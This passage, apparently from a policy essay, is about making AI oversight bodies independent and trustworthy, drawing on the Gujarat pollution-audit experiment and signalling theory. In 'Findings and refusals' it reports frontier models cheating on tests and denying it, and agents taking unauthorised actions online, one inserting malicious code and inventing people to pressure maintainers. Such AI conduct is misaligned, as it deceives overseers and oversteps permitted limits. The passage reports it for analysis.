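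Inspectors who have worked at an AI developer bring knowledge from that job, and perhaps old loyalties, while the hope of a future job at a developer gives inspectors a reason to be lenient now. An oversight body therefore loses less knowledge by barring inspectors from joining a developer for two years after they leave than by refusing to hire people who have worked at one. The two-year ban does make the work less attractive, so the body may have to pay more.

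Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and their auditors, in either direction, but they recognise that strict rules could leave too few experts. As a compromise, a recent employee could answer narrow technical questions while someone else leads the audit. The lead auditor should own no direct stake in the company.

Beliefs can bias an evaluator, just as money can. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI a grave danger. Strong beliefs about a risk don't make an evaluator's tests wrong, but they are a good reason to have people with different beliefs repeat those tests.

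### The Gujarat experiment

The conflict of interest is more direct when developers choose and pay their own auditors. A large field experiment tested the effect of having someone else choose and pay the auditors.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily have to submit a yearly audit. A private firm visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the firm. On paper the rules were strict: audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to audit.

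The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audit system produced unreliable information (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

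The researchers worked with the regulator to put a random half of 473 factories under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
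- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also rechecked factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

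Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from better firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

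The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But it can't be the whole explanation, because auditors were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, before the bonus existed. Doing the work properly also cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making up the readings, and the gap between the best and worst pay was only 17,500, too little to cover the difference. Auditors may have feared losing future work, or they may have had less reason to lie once the factory was no longer their customer.

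Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They followed the factories for only two years and warn that the engineers doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

They also cite a study of credit ratings that points to the same conclusion. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

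### Could the same system work for AI?

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes something similar for AI in the United States. It objects that safety claims rest entirely on tests by developers or by evaluators the developers chose. That is a little overstated, since government institutes also test models, but the conflict of interest is real.

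Under one proposal, a federal clearinghouse would set minimum standards for AI auditors and accredit those who meet them. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system, and the clearinghouse would assign each one an auditor. Auditors would have no reason to cultivate a reputation for leniency, because developers could not choose who audited them.

Brundage and colleagues also want to move away from payment by the developer, but they don't recommend a replacement because there is little evidence about the alternatives. These include a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by business customers or insurers. They find insurers promising, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But if a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

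As long as developers pay their own auditors, auditors can at least avoid depending on one client. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their revenue. Staying under that limit would be difficult in frontier AI because there are few developers. An auditor with five clients must get at least 20% of its revenue from one of them.

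The Gujarat results may not carry over, partly because the clearinghouse would be voluntary, so developers with the most to hide could stay out. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, around 30% of factories submitted none in a given year, with signs that especially dirty ones were among them. A legal requirement would help, and according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

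AI is also harder to measure than smoke. Competent laboratories should get similar results from the same chimney, but competent AI evaluators may use different tests and disagree about what counts as dangerous. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports widespread questions about the state of the science. If an auditor's pay depended on matching a second evaluator's results, the auditor could lose money for finding a danger the second evaluator missed.

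One alternative would be to test auditors with a planted problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the worker reports it. Similarly, a clearinghouse could give auditors a model with a deliberately hidden dangerous ability and count how many find it. Auditors might realize they are being tested, and planted dangers may be easier to find than natural ones, but the test would at least have a known right answer.

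Random assignment has a drawback when auditors are scarce and specialised, because it could send a biologist to test a model's hacking skills. The clearinghouse could choose at random among suitable specialists, but if there are only two, the developer will soon know both. New auditors also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex fields such as financial auditing, and the same argument applies to AI.

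The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. For example, a developer might use a certificate for its model's chemistry tests to reassure people about a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Honest auditors can't prevent this if whoever sets their task leaves out the important questions.

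### Independence from politicians

An oversight body can also lose its independence to the government. A minister who wants a national AI company to succeed could cut a testing institute's budget, appoint a friendly director or dismiss one who objects to a release. The usual protections are multi-year funding, staggered fixed terms, appointments that involve more than one institution, and a rule that the government may dismiss officials only for misconduct or neglect.

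American law now rules out the last of these for most agencies. In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving a cause. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on June 29, 2026, that the firing was lawful. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that presidents can now remove the heads of most independent agencies at will, although the Court protected the Federal Reserve the same day.

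According to Business Report's *Supreme Court redefines presidential authority over independent agencies*, the Court reasoned that officials who use executive power must remain accountable to the president. This is a serious democratic argument, because voters can replace a president whose policies they dislike but not an AI regulator whom nobody may dismiss. An overly cautious regulator could keep useful medicines or tools from millions of people, and an overly lax one could put them in danger. The public should have some way to correct either mistake.

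A sensible division lets elected politicians decide policy but keeps them out of individual findings. A legislature should decide how much risk society accepts in return for the benefits of AI, because that is partly a question of values. Whether a particular model can break into a power station's computers is a question of fact, and the answer shouldn't depend on which party is in power. Legislators who dislike a finding can change the law in public, but they shouldn't be able to get the laboratory to change the finding.

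The division is imperfect because testers make value judgements when they decide how much evidence is enough. It is also hard to secure in the United States after the Slaughter ruling. An agency that can stop a release exercises executive power, so the president can probably dismiss its head. A body that only tests and advises might be easier to protect, but it couldn't stop a release.

Garcia and Siegel Singh see the ruling as a reason to rely on private auditors. Brundage and colleagues also favor mostly private auditing under public supervision, partly so that no single institution controls all the oversight. Both proposals still leave some room for political influence. Garcia and Siegel Singh want the government to oversee auditing firms directly, so an administration with influence over the clearinghouse might use it to exclude auditors it disliked.

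### The power to get answers and stop a release

A body with no legal powers depends on the goodwill of the companies it oversees. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in most evaluations voluntarily and largely control the terms. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get to see the next model. The legal power to demand access therefore helps a body get the information it needs and makes it freer to criticize the companies.

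An oversight body's power to demand answers needs penalties for refusing and for answering falsely. Auditors without legal powers can still treat an unexplained refusal as a bad sign and report it as one, as financial auditors do. That works only if customers, insurers or a regulator care about the report.

Gujarat provides some evidence that sanctions matter. When the regulator acted against factories that polluted at more than ten times the legal limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time. For factories less than 1.5 times over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest information seems to have improved behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on it.

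An AI regulator could have the power to refuse permission before a release, to halt a model already in use, or both. Relying on the power to halt is less disruptive because most models can reach the public without delay. But once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, no regulator can recall all the copies, so only refusing permission before the release would have helped.

The harm these powers do depends heavily on how accurate the body's tests are. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. A regulator that catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones will stop 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones. This is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about six times as much harm as stopping a safe one. If better testing cuts the false alarm rate to 2%, the regulator stops only about 20 safe models, and the threshold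 falls to about 1.2 times as much harm.

The six-to-one test is easy to pass for catastrophic dangers but may not be for ordinary faults. A regulator therefore also needs milder options, such as requiring a fix or limiting who can use a model, because it will often do nothing if its only alternative is a ban.

### Publishing findings and reasons

Even an independent oversight body with strong powers can withhold bad news unless it has a duty to publish. For every evaluation, it should have to publish what it examined, what access it had, how long it spent, what it found and why it reached its decision. If it could choose which reports to release, it could release only the flattering ones.

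Because the PCAOB publishes its inspection results, outsiders can check them for unusual patterns. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) examines a sudden drop between 2024 and 2025 in the faults that the PCAOB found in audits by the four largest accounting firms. It calculates that a drop this large would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but they let outsiders see that the drop needed explaining.

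Some AI findings are too dangerous to publish. A report that explains exactly how a model helped a tester design a weapon could help a terrorist do the same. Publishing the test questions is also a problem, because a developer could train its next model to pass the test.

Governments can also use security as an excuse for secrecy. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy criticised US agencies for disclosing so little about how they test frontier models, and sued them. The government then released 132 pages of records, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes as only "very partly" revealing the evaluation framework.

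The best protection against unjustified secrecy is to decide in advance what an oversight body may withhold. The list could include instructions that would help someone cause harm, unfixed security holes, test questions still in use and genuine trade secrets. Embarrassment and the fear of alarming people should not count as reasons to withhold information. They helped keep Japanese officials from being frank about nuclear power and British officials from being frank about beef. The body should also say when it has removed something and give the general reason.

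When an oversight body redacts a report, readers have to take its word for what it removed unless someone else has seen the full text. The AI evaluator METR read an unredacted version of a document that Anthropic had published with redactions, and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. A court or a legislative committee could do the same for a government institute. Secrecy should also expire, since a security hole that a company fixed three years ago is rarely still dangerous.

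Brundage and colleagues note that public reports of safety incidents can bring hostile coverage, which gives companies a reason to hide problems and evaluators a reason to soften their conclusions. A regulator may learn more if it lets engineers report near misses confidentially and publishes only what the reports have in common.

### Checking the overseer

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance, asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her company could profit from the answer, but it is the right question, because even skilled, independent people make mistakes and are often the last to notice them.

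Different reviewers catch different mistakes. Courts can decide whether a body followed the law and treated people fairly. Legislatures can question its leaders and examine its spending. Neither can easily tell whether a test of a model's hacking skills was sound, so outside experts should repeat a random sample of the body's work. If they repeat the work behind 20% of its reports, and the body has falsified ten reports, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that they will check at least one of the ten.

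The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence here that such checks work, though it combined them with other changes. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules after the engineers began backchecking there. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit.

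The number of faults an overseer finds is not enough to judge it by, because that number depends on both the quality of the work inspected and the thoroughness of the inspectors. In a letter to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), US senators Warren and Whitehouse noted that it had found deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in one year, and questioned whether it was doing its job. But a rate that high could result from bad audits or from thorough inspections. Having a second team inspect the same audits would help separate these explanations.

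Political review can reduce an industry's influence over its overseer or increase it. Senators urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, which appoints the PCAOB's members, to replace the whole board for going easy on auditors, and in 2021 the commission began to do so. The same commission made the industry-friendly appointments of 2026. Because the power to replace an overseer's leaders can have either effect, it is safer to have several reviewers who answer to different people.

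Court review pushes a regulator toward leniency unless the law also lets citizens' groups challenge it for failing to act. A company that loses millions of dollars because a regulator was too strict has a strong reason to sue. When a regulator is too lenient, the harm may be spread over millions of people who each have less reason to sue, or it may not have happened yet.

Reviewers also need to hear from insiders, who may be afraid to speak up, as some of the aviation regulator's representatives at Boeing were. Whistleblower protection should cover staff at the oversight body as well as at the developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the highest level of assurance include rewards for exposing concealment. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and some will contain dangerous information, so the oversight body needs a secure channel and someone competent to investigate.

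Finally, an oversight body should investigate its own errors. If it clears a model that turns out to be dangerous, it should find out whether its testers lacked time, skill or access, or whether a manager ignored them, and publish its findings. A separate investigator is better for serious cases, because a regulator may be slow to conclude that its poor oversight contributed to an accident.

All this takes money and staff time, and a well-funded company can use appeals to delay a decision it dislikes. Setting deadlines and keeping an emergency halt in force while a court considers it both help.

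### A checklist

| Feature | What to ask about an oversight body | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise and access | Can its staff do the tests themselves? Can they examine the model without its safeguards, and see the company's records? | High pay, and a risk of leaks |
| Independence | Who pays it, chooses it and can dismiss its leaders? Where may its staff work next? | Fewer available experts, and weaker democratic control |
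| Power | Can it demand information and punish lies? Can it refuse or halt a release? | Delays to safe products |
| Publication | Must it publish every finding, with reasons? Who checks what it leaves out? | Security risks, and less candour from companies |
| Review | Who repeats its work and hears appeals? Are whistleblowers safe? Does it investigate its own mistakes? | Slower decisions, and openings for political or legal pressure |

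## How can a trustworthy body show that it is one?

In 2006 Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, held a public symposium about using fuel containing plutonium at the Ikata power plant. Fifteen people gave opinions or asked questions. The plant's owner had arranged for ten of them to speak, after NISA's head of public relations asked it to get its employees to take part. The Japan Times' *Panel confirms fix was in at nuclear public meetings* (2011) describes similar requests before two other symposiums. The chairman of the panel that investigated the requests thought the official had not realised that making them was wrong.

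The code of conduct of NISA, Japan's former nuclear regulator, listed "neutrality and justice", as Inajima and Okada reported in *Chubu Says Japan Regulator Sought to Sway Public on Atomic Power* (2011). The agency that replaced it, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, promises to decide "free from any outside pressure or bias". The new agency has been far more independent than the old one, but nobody could have learned that by comparing the two statements. Similarly, a resident at the Ikata symposium could not have told the planted speakers from her neighbors.

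To show that it is trustworthy, an oversight body has to do something that a captured one would not do. A captured body can publish principles, hold consultations and call itself independent, and its staff may even believe what they write.

### What makes a signal believable?

In economics, a signal is an observable act or feature from which outsiders infer a hidden quality. The standard account comes from the job market, where an employer can't see how productive an applicant will be. In the main example of Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and able workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs less able workers 1 but able workers only ½, because able people find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

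- The less able workers stay away if 2 − *y* is less than 1, so *y* must be above 1.
- The able workers get the education if 2 − *y*/2 is more than 1, so *y* must be below 2.

Any education requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the groups perfectly, even if it teaches them nothing useful. If education were equally hard for both groups to get, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

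In 2001 the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta applied this reasoning to trust. Someone deciding whether to trust a stranger looks for signs of honesty, but a dishonest stranger, whom they called a mimic, has a reason to imitate those signs. A taxi driver in a dangerous city has to decide whether a passenger is harmless, and also whether the signs that he is harmless are genuine. A robber can easily smile, but would find it much harder to imitate a passenger who comes out of a hospital on crutches with a nurse the driver knows.

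A signal fully separates good oversight bodies from captured ones if it meets two conditions:

- For a good body, the signal costs less than being trusted is worth.
- For a captured body, the signal costs more than being trusted is worth.

Publishing a harsh report about a large developer can be riskier for a captured institute than for an independent one, partly because the captured institute has someone to please. An independent institute's staff may face some unpleasant meetings, while a captured institute's director may lose the job he hoped to get at the developer, or the support of the minister who protects his budget.

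Being trusted can also be worth more to an honest body than to a dishonest one. Przepiorka and Diekmann's *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* models people who differ in how long they expect a relationship to last. Suppose an honest body gains 3 in each year that people trust it, and each year has an 80% chance of being followed by another. On average it will gain 15 in total. A dishonest body gains 5 by abusing people's trust once, and then they stop trusting it. Either body gets 1 if nobody ever trusts it. Being trusted is worth 14 extra to the honest body and 4 extra to the dishonest one, so if a signal earns trust but reduces a body's gains by between 4 and 14, only the honest body benefits from sending it.

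This argument is weaker for regulators because it assumes people find out quickly when someone has abused their trust. NISA lasted for ten years before the tsunami. A captured body that expects to go undetected for that long can value trust as much as an honest one, so it can be just as willing to make expensive gestures. The public also pays for many of these gestures. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists investment in testing facilities among the "sunk costs" that can make a commitment to AI safety believable, but a new laboratory costs a captured institute's managers very little. An act that angers the people who captured the body is usually a better signal than an expensive one.

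Spence distinguishes signals from "indices", which are features that their holder can't change. An agency usually can't change which ministry it belongs to or who appoints its director. These facts are worth checking because the agency can't fake them, although the government that designed the agency may have had its own reasons for making it look independent.

### How much should a signal change your mind?

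In practice, signals rarely separate independent oversight bodies from captured ones perfectly. Some captured bodies will send a signal that badly damages their own interests, and some independent ones won't send it. An outsider can still learn a lot from these signals, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all oversight bodies are independent and half are captured. The table shows how often each kind does two things in its first few years, and what a citizen who knows only this should conclude.

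| What the citizen sees | Independent bodies | Captured bodies | Chance that this body is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes a statement of principles | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| It publishes no statement | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| It publishes a finding that embarrasses a powerful developer | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| It publishes no such finding | 40% | 90% | 31% |

The figure in the third row is 60/(60 + 10), or about 86%. A statement of principles barely changes the estimate because almost every oversight body publishes one. Its absence is more informative but rare.

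If a body never embarrasses anyone, the estimated probability that it is independent falls from 50% to 31%. That is a reason for suspicion but not proof of capture, since four in ten independent bodies are silent too. They may be new, or the developers they test may have been careful. If citizens treated silence as proof of capture, an honest body would be under pressure to exaggerate its findings.

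In a country where only one body in ten is independent, the same embarrassing finding raises the probability that the body is independent from 10% to just 40%. People who have lived under corrupt regulators can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence than others.

The figures also change when captured bodies learn what outsiders are looking for. If 50% of them start publishing findings that look embarrassing, seeing such a finding raises the estimate that a body is trustworthy to only 55%.

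### Findings and refusals

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Two weeks later the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 test runs. *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026) reports that 17 of the 19 incidents involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on its maintainers. A human reviewer spotted the code and rejected it.

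An institute that has no legal right to test models risks losing access to them when it publishes findings like these. In September there were reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give the institute their new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. The timing doesn't prove that the findings were the reason, but an institute that wanted above all to keep its access would have been tempted to publish less.

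A captured body could publish adverse findings for show. It could harshly criticize a start-up that has no lobbyists, or an old model that a large developer is about to retire. It could report a serious flaw only after the developer had fixed it, so that the report reflects well on both of them. A body captured by one developer might even be glad to publish harsh findings about that developer's rivals.

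Some critical findings can help a developer. A report that its model is frighteningly skilled at hacking, for example, may impress customers and investors. A finding that the developer's safeguards don't work, or that the developer misled the testers, is harder to use as advertising. So when a body publishes something critical, it helps to ask who lost money or standing because of it. The most convincing record includes findings against each of the powerful developers and against any company that the government especially wants to succeed.

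Refusals are harder for most people to see, but they can be good evidence that a body is trustworthy. A testing institute might refuse to give an opinion on a model because it had only three days to test the model, or an auditor might turn down a client that wanted to edit the report. But a captured body could refuse a weak company as easily as it could criticise one.

A single refusal doesn't prove much. When NISA asked Chubu Electric to write friendly questions for a symposium about its Hamaoka plant, Chubu said it declined because this would violate its own rules. The refusal was creditable, but Chubu told the public about it only in 2011, when NISA was already in disgrace, and its staff later manipulated earthquake data for the same plant.

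### Commitments and tests that others can repeat

A body can also publish a threshold before it tests anything. For example, it could announce that it will object to the release of any model that completes a certain kind of cyberattack in more than one attempt in ten. If a model from a favored company then succeeds in three attempts out of ten, the body has to object or break its word in public. CSET calls this way of making a commitment believable "tying hands".

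An oversight body could cheat by setting the threshold so high that no model will reach it, or by describing it so vaguely that nobody can say whether one has. Less obviously, it could keep a strict threshold but test the model badly, since a model given poor tools will get a low score. Outsiders therefore need to know how the body ran the test as well as where it set the threshold.

Fixed rules also limit the use of expert judgement. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares two ways of checking financial auditors. In one, expert reviewers see some private evidence about the case and then decide how closely to check it. In the other, inspectors have no such evidence but commit to a level of checking before the auditors start work. Commitment makes auditors more careful because they know in advance that the checks will come, but expert judgement directs the checks to where they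 are most needed.

Suppose, for illustration, that two of the incentives in Gao and colleagues' model are both set at 0.8. Reviewers who have no useful private evidence then look hard enough to uncover 37% of bad audits, while inspectors who commit in advance uncover 48%. Reviewers who could recognise every bad audit at once would choose to uncover 80%, and would waste no effort on good ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that reviewers' judgement is better than committing in advance only if their evidence is good enough.

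A body that tests AI should keep some room for judgement, because a new model may be dangerous in a way that nobody wrote a rule for. It could keep its published thresholds and depart from them when it has a good reason, provided that it publishes the reason too. A captured body could still make excuses, but experts would be able to read them, and a long list of exceptions for the same company would be hard to explain.

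Tests that others can repeat are among the hardest signals to fake, as long as somebody does repeat them. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) uses game theory to show that the amount of mimicry depends more on how much its targets care about catching it than on how much the mimics want to succeed. As a simplified example, suppose repeating a test takes a university laboratory one unit of effort, and catching a faked result is worth 20 units to it. Repeating tests is worthwhile only if the laboratory thinks that more than 5% of them are fake. When fakes are rarer than that, it stops checking, and faking becomes safe again. So the share of fakes tends to settle at around 5%. If catching one were worth 100 units, the share would settle at around 1%.

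An institute that publishes its methods can still cheat if no one has the money or motivation to check them. Grants for repeating its tests, or prizes for finding mistakes, would make its openness much stronger evidence that it is trustworthy. Outsiders also need access to the version of the model that the institute tested, which they can get only if the developer grants it or the law requires it.

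### Mistakes and predictions

In its August report, the UK institute admitted that its own design choices had contributed to what happened. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, which is normal in such tests. A captured or badly run body would prefer to blame the models.

However, people outside the institute had seen parts of this incident, including the reviewer who rejected the malicious code. Hiding it would have been risky, so admitting it is somewhat weaker evidence of honesty than an admission nobody could have forced. A body can also fake humility by correcting spelling mistakes and wrong dates while ignoring serious errors. The best corrections change a conclusion, disadvantage the body in some way, and come before a journalist or a court finds the mistake.

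Predictions are a better test of competence than of independence. Suppose an institute publishes 100 predictions about what newly released models will do within a year, and 10 of them come true. One common way to grade them is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. An institute that knows only the overall rate could give every event a 10% chance and score 0.09. A more skilled institute might give 16 events a 50% chance and the other 84 a chance of about 2%. If 8 events in the first group and 2 in the second happened, it would score 0.06.

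An institute can improve its score without any skill by predicting easy things, or by wording its predictions so loosely that it can decide afterwards whether they came true. A good warning may also prevent the event it predicts. If the institute warns that criminals will probably use a model to steal passwords and the developer fixes the problem, the prediction looks wrong. Nobody can build up a record on catastrophes that happen once in a generation. Even so, an institute that volunteers to have its reassurances graded in public for ten years gives some evidence that it isn't captured, because very few captured bodies would do so.

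Written documents have become much weaker signals of trustworthiness. A thorough-looking 200-page safety report used to show at least that a team had spent months on it, and it no longer does. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who show how good they are through the quality of what they produce. In the model, AI help changes how hard it is to imitate good work, and under some conditions good and bad producers end up producing work of the same quality.

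*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes how AI companies satisfy regulators with visible signs of responsibility when those are cheaper than making their systems safer. It cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, almost none of which included means of enforcement. Oversight bodies can do the same with strategies, advisory panels and annual reports.

A body's past conduct can reveal more if it wasn't trying to impress anyone at the time. In *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Székely (2014) had people decide how much money to share, without telling them that others would later use this decision to judge whether to trust them. Participants could then make a second decision, knowing that others would see it. Those who had been very generous or very mean mostly let their first decision stand. Those in between were the most likely to make a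 second one, often to avoid being mistaken for the mean ones. An institute's old inspection records and emails, when a court or parliament obtains them, are a little like that first decision.

Signalling can also be unnecessary, or even harmful. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran experiments in Britain, Russia and Switzerland in which people could pay to show they were trustworthy. This option did not raise overall trust, and under some conditions it lowered it. Many players with no long-term interest in being honest were honest anyway, so there was less need to tell people apart. If most oversight staff are conscientious, demanding elaborate proof from them may waste time they could have spent testing models.

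### Can ordinary people read the signals?

Few citizens will ever look up a Brier score. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher, is nevertheless optimistic about how well lay people can judge experts. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that they can work out whom to believe without understanding the science, by asking about four things:

- **Expertise.** Does the person have a degree in the subject, do research in it, and have the respect of others who do? Anderson ranks people on a scale that runs from lay people up to leaders of the field.
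- **Honesty.** Does anyone who benefits from the claim pay the person making it? Has this person faked data or misrepresented opponents before?
- **Responsibility.** Does the expert share data, submit to review by other experts, and answer objections instead of just repeating the claim?
- **Consensus.** Do most of the trustworthy experts agree? If they don't yet, Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgement.

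She shows how this works for global warming and concludes that it is easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web. She is probably right about global warming, because there are large reviews of the research and formal statements from scientific academies.

Trustworthiness is harder to show in AI oversight. The scale of expertise works badly in a young field where some of the best testers have no doctorate and publish on their own websites instead of in journals. There may be no consensus about a new model, and a government deciding whether to allow its release can't suspend judgement for several years. Some of the data is secret for good reasons, so refusing to share it doesn't show that the body is irresponsible.

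The questions about honesty and answering objections carry over much better. A citizen can find out who funds an auditor. If critics complain that a test was too short, she can see whether the body replies with an explanation or repeats that its methods are rigorous. But a skilled public relations department can write something that sounds like an answer, and she may need knowledge she lacks to tell whether it is one.

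Even people who could do all this may not want to. Anderson points out that American public opinion on global warming lagged well behind the scientific consensus. She argues that this was partly because people found it hard to judge experts when media reports misled them and they spent time mostly with others who shared their opinions.

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues against asking so much of the public. Banks and employers use AI systems on people who didn't choose them and often don't know about them, so most people can neither inspect nor refuse these systems. The public needs an authority with the skill to examine AI and the power to punish those who break the rules, and needs to see it working. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Richards compares this with food, aviation and medicines, which people rarely worry about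 because they believe that somebody regulates them and punishes breaches.

Many researchers try to make AI trustworthy to the public by explaining how a model reaches its decisions. Knowles and Richards think these explanations help auditors but could reduce public trust, because they imply that everybody has to check the system for themselves. They would rather see regulators announce publicly when they have found a harmful system and had it withdrawn. They would also like people to bring lawsuits, which over time would build up known cases of acceptable and unacceptable AI.

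This is a theoretical argument, and they did not test it on anyone. It is persuasive about explanations, because an applicant who learns how a neural network processes her loan application still knows very little about whether anyone will stop the bank from mistreating her. The comparison with aviation is less reassuring after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Passengers had felt safe for the reason Richards gives, but the regulator had missed the fault.

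Visible enforcement is also a signal, so the two conditions apply to it. A captured regulator can publicize a fine that a giant company will earn back within hours. Citizens still have to judge the authority, and some of Anderson's questions are the best tools they have for doing so.

### Journalists, courts and campaigners

Most people will hear about an oversight body from someone else, and each kind of intermediary sees some signals better than others. Courts can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so they are good at uncovering what a body did in private, but they are slow and act only when somebody brings a case. Campaign groups may read every report a regulator publishes, but they need donations and may raise more money by alarming people than by reassuring them.

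Journalists work fast, and whether they investigate or guess depends on how much effort investigating takes, as in the game with commentators. They also choose what is newsworthy, which may not be what is most informative about the overseer. The UK institute's August report contained both a dramatic story about AI agents and an admission about how the institute had set up its test. The headlines of 吕's article and of Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) were about the models. That is reasonable news judgement, but a reader who saw only the headlines would have missed the admission, which was better evidence of the institute's honesty.

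All this helps only people who believe the intermediary. When the citizen saw for herself that a body had embarrassed a powerful developer, her estimate rose from 50% to 86%. Suppose she hears about it from a newspaper instead, and thinks the paper would report such a finding 90% of the time if it existed. If she also thinks there is a 5% chance that the paper would run the story without a real finding behind it, her estimate rises to 81%. If she puts that chance at 50%, the same story raises her estimate to only 58%.

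If a second newspaper checks the story for itself, and she trusts it as little as the first, her estimate rises from 58% to about 66%. If it copied the first paper's article, her estimate should stay at 58%. Praise from an unlikely source can raise her estimate more than several friendly reports, for example when a campaign group that has sued a regulator twice admits that the regulator's latest investigation was thorough.

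An oversight body should therefore make its evidence available to a wide range of people, including its critics. People who distrust national newspapers may still believe a trade union, a family doctor or a professional association. Scientists may be especially useful because, as *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust* (Baghramian and Panizza) reports, surveys have not shown the same fall in trust in scientific expertise as in politicians and the media. The paper adds that trust has still broken down over some subjects, such as vaccination and climate change.

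Some people will distrust every source of information about an oversight body, occasionally with good reason. The body cannot change their minds with any finding, refusal or correction, because they will never believe that it happened as described.

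## What raises public trust in regulators, and would it work for a bad one?

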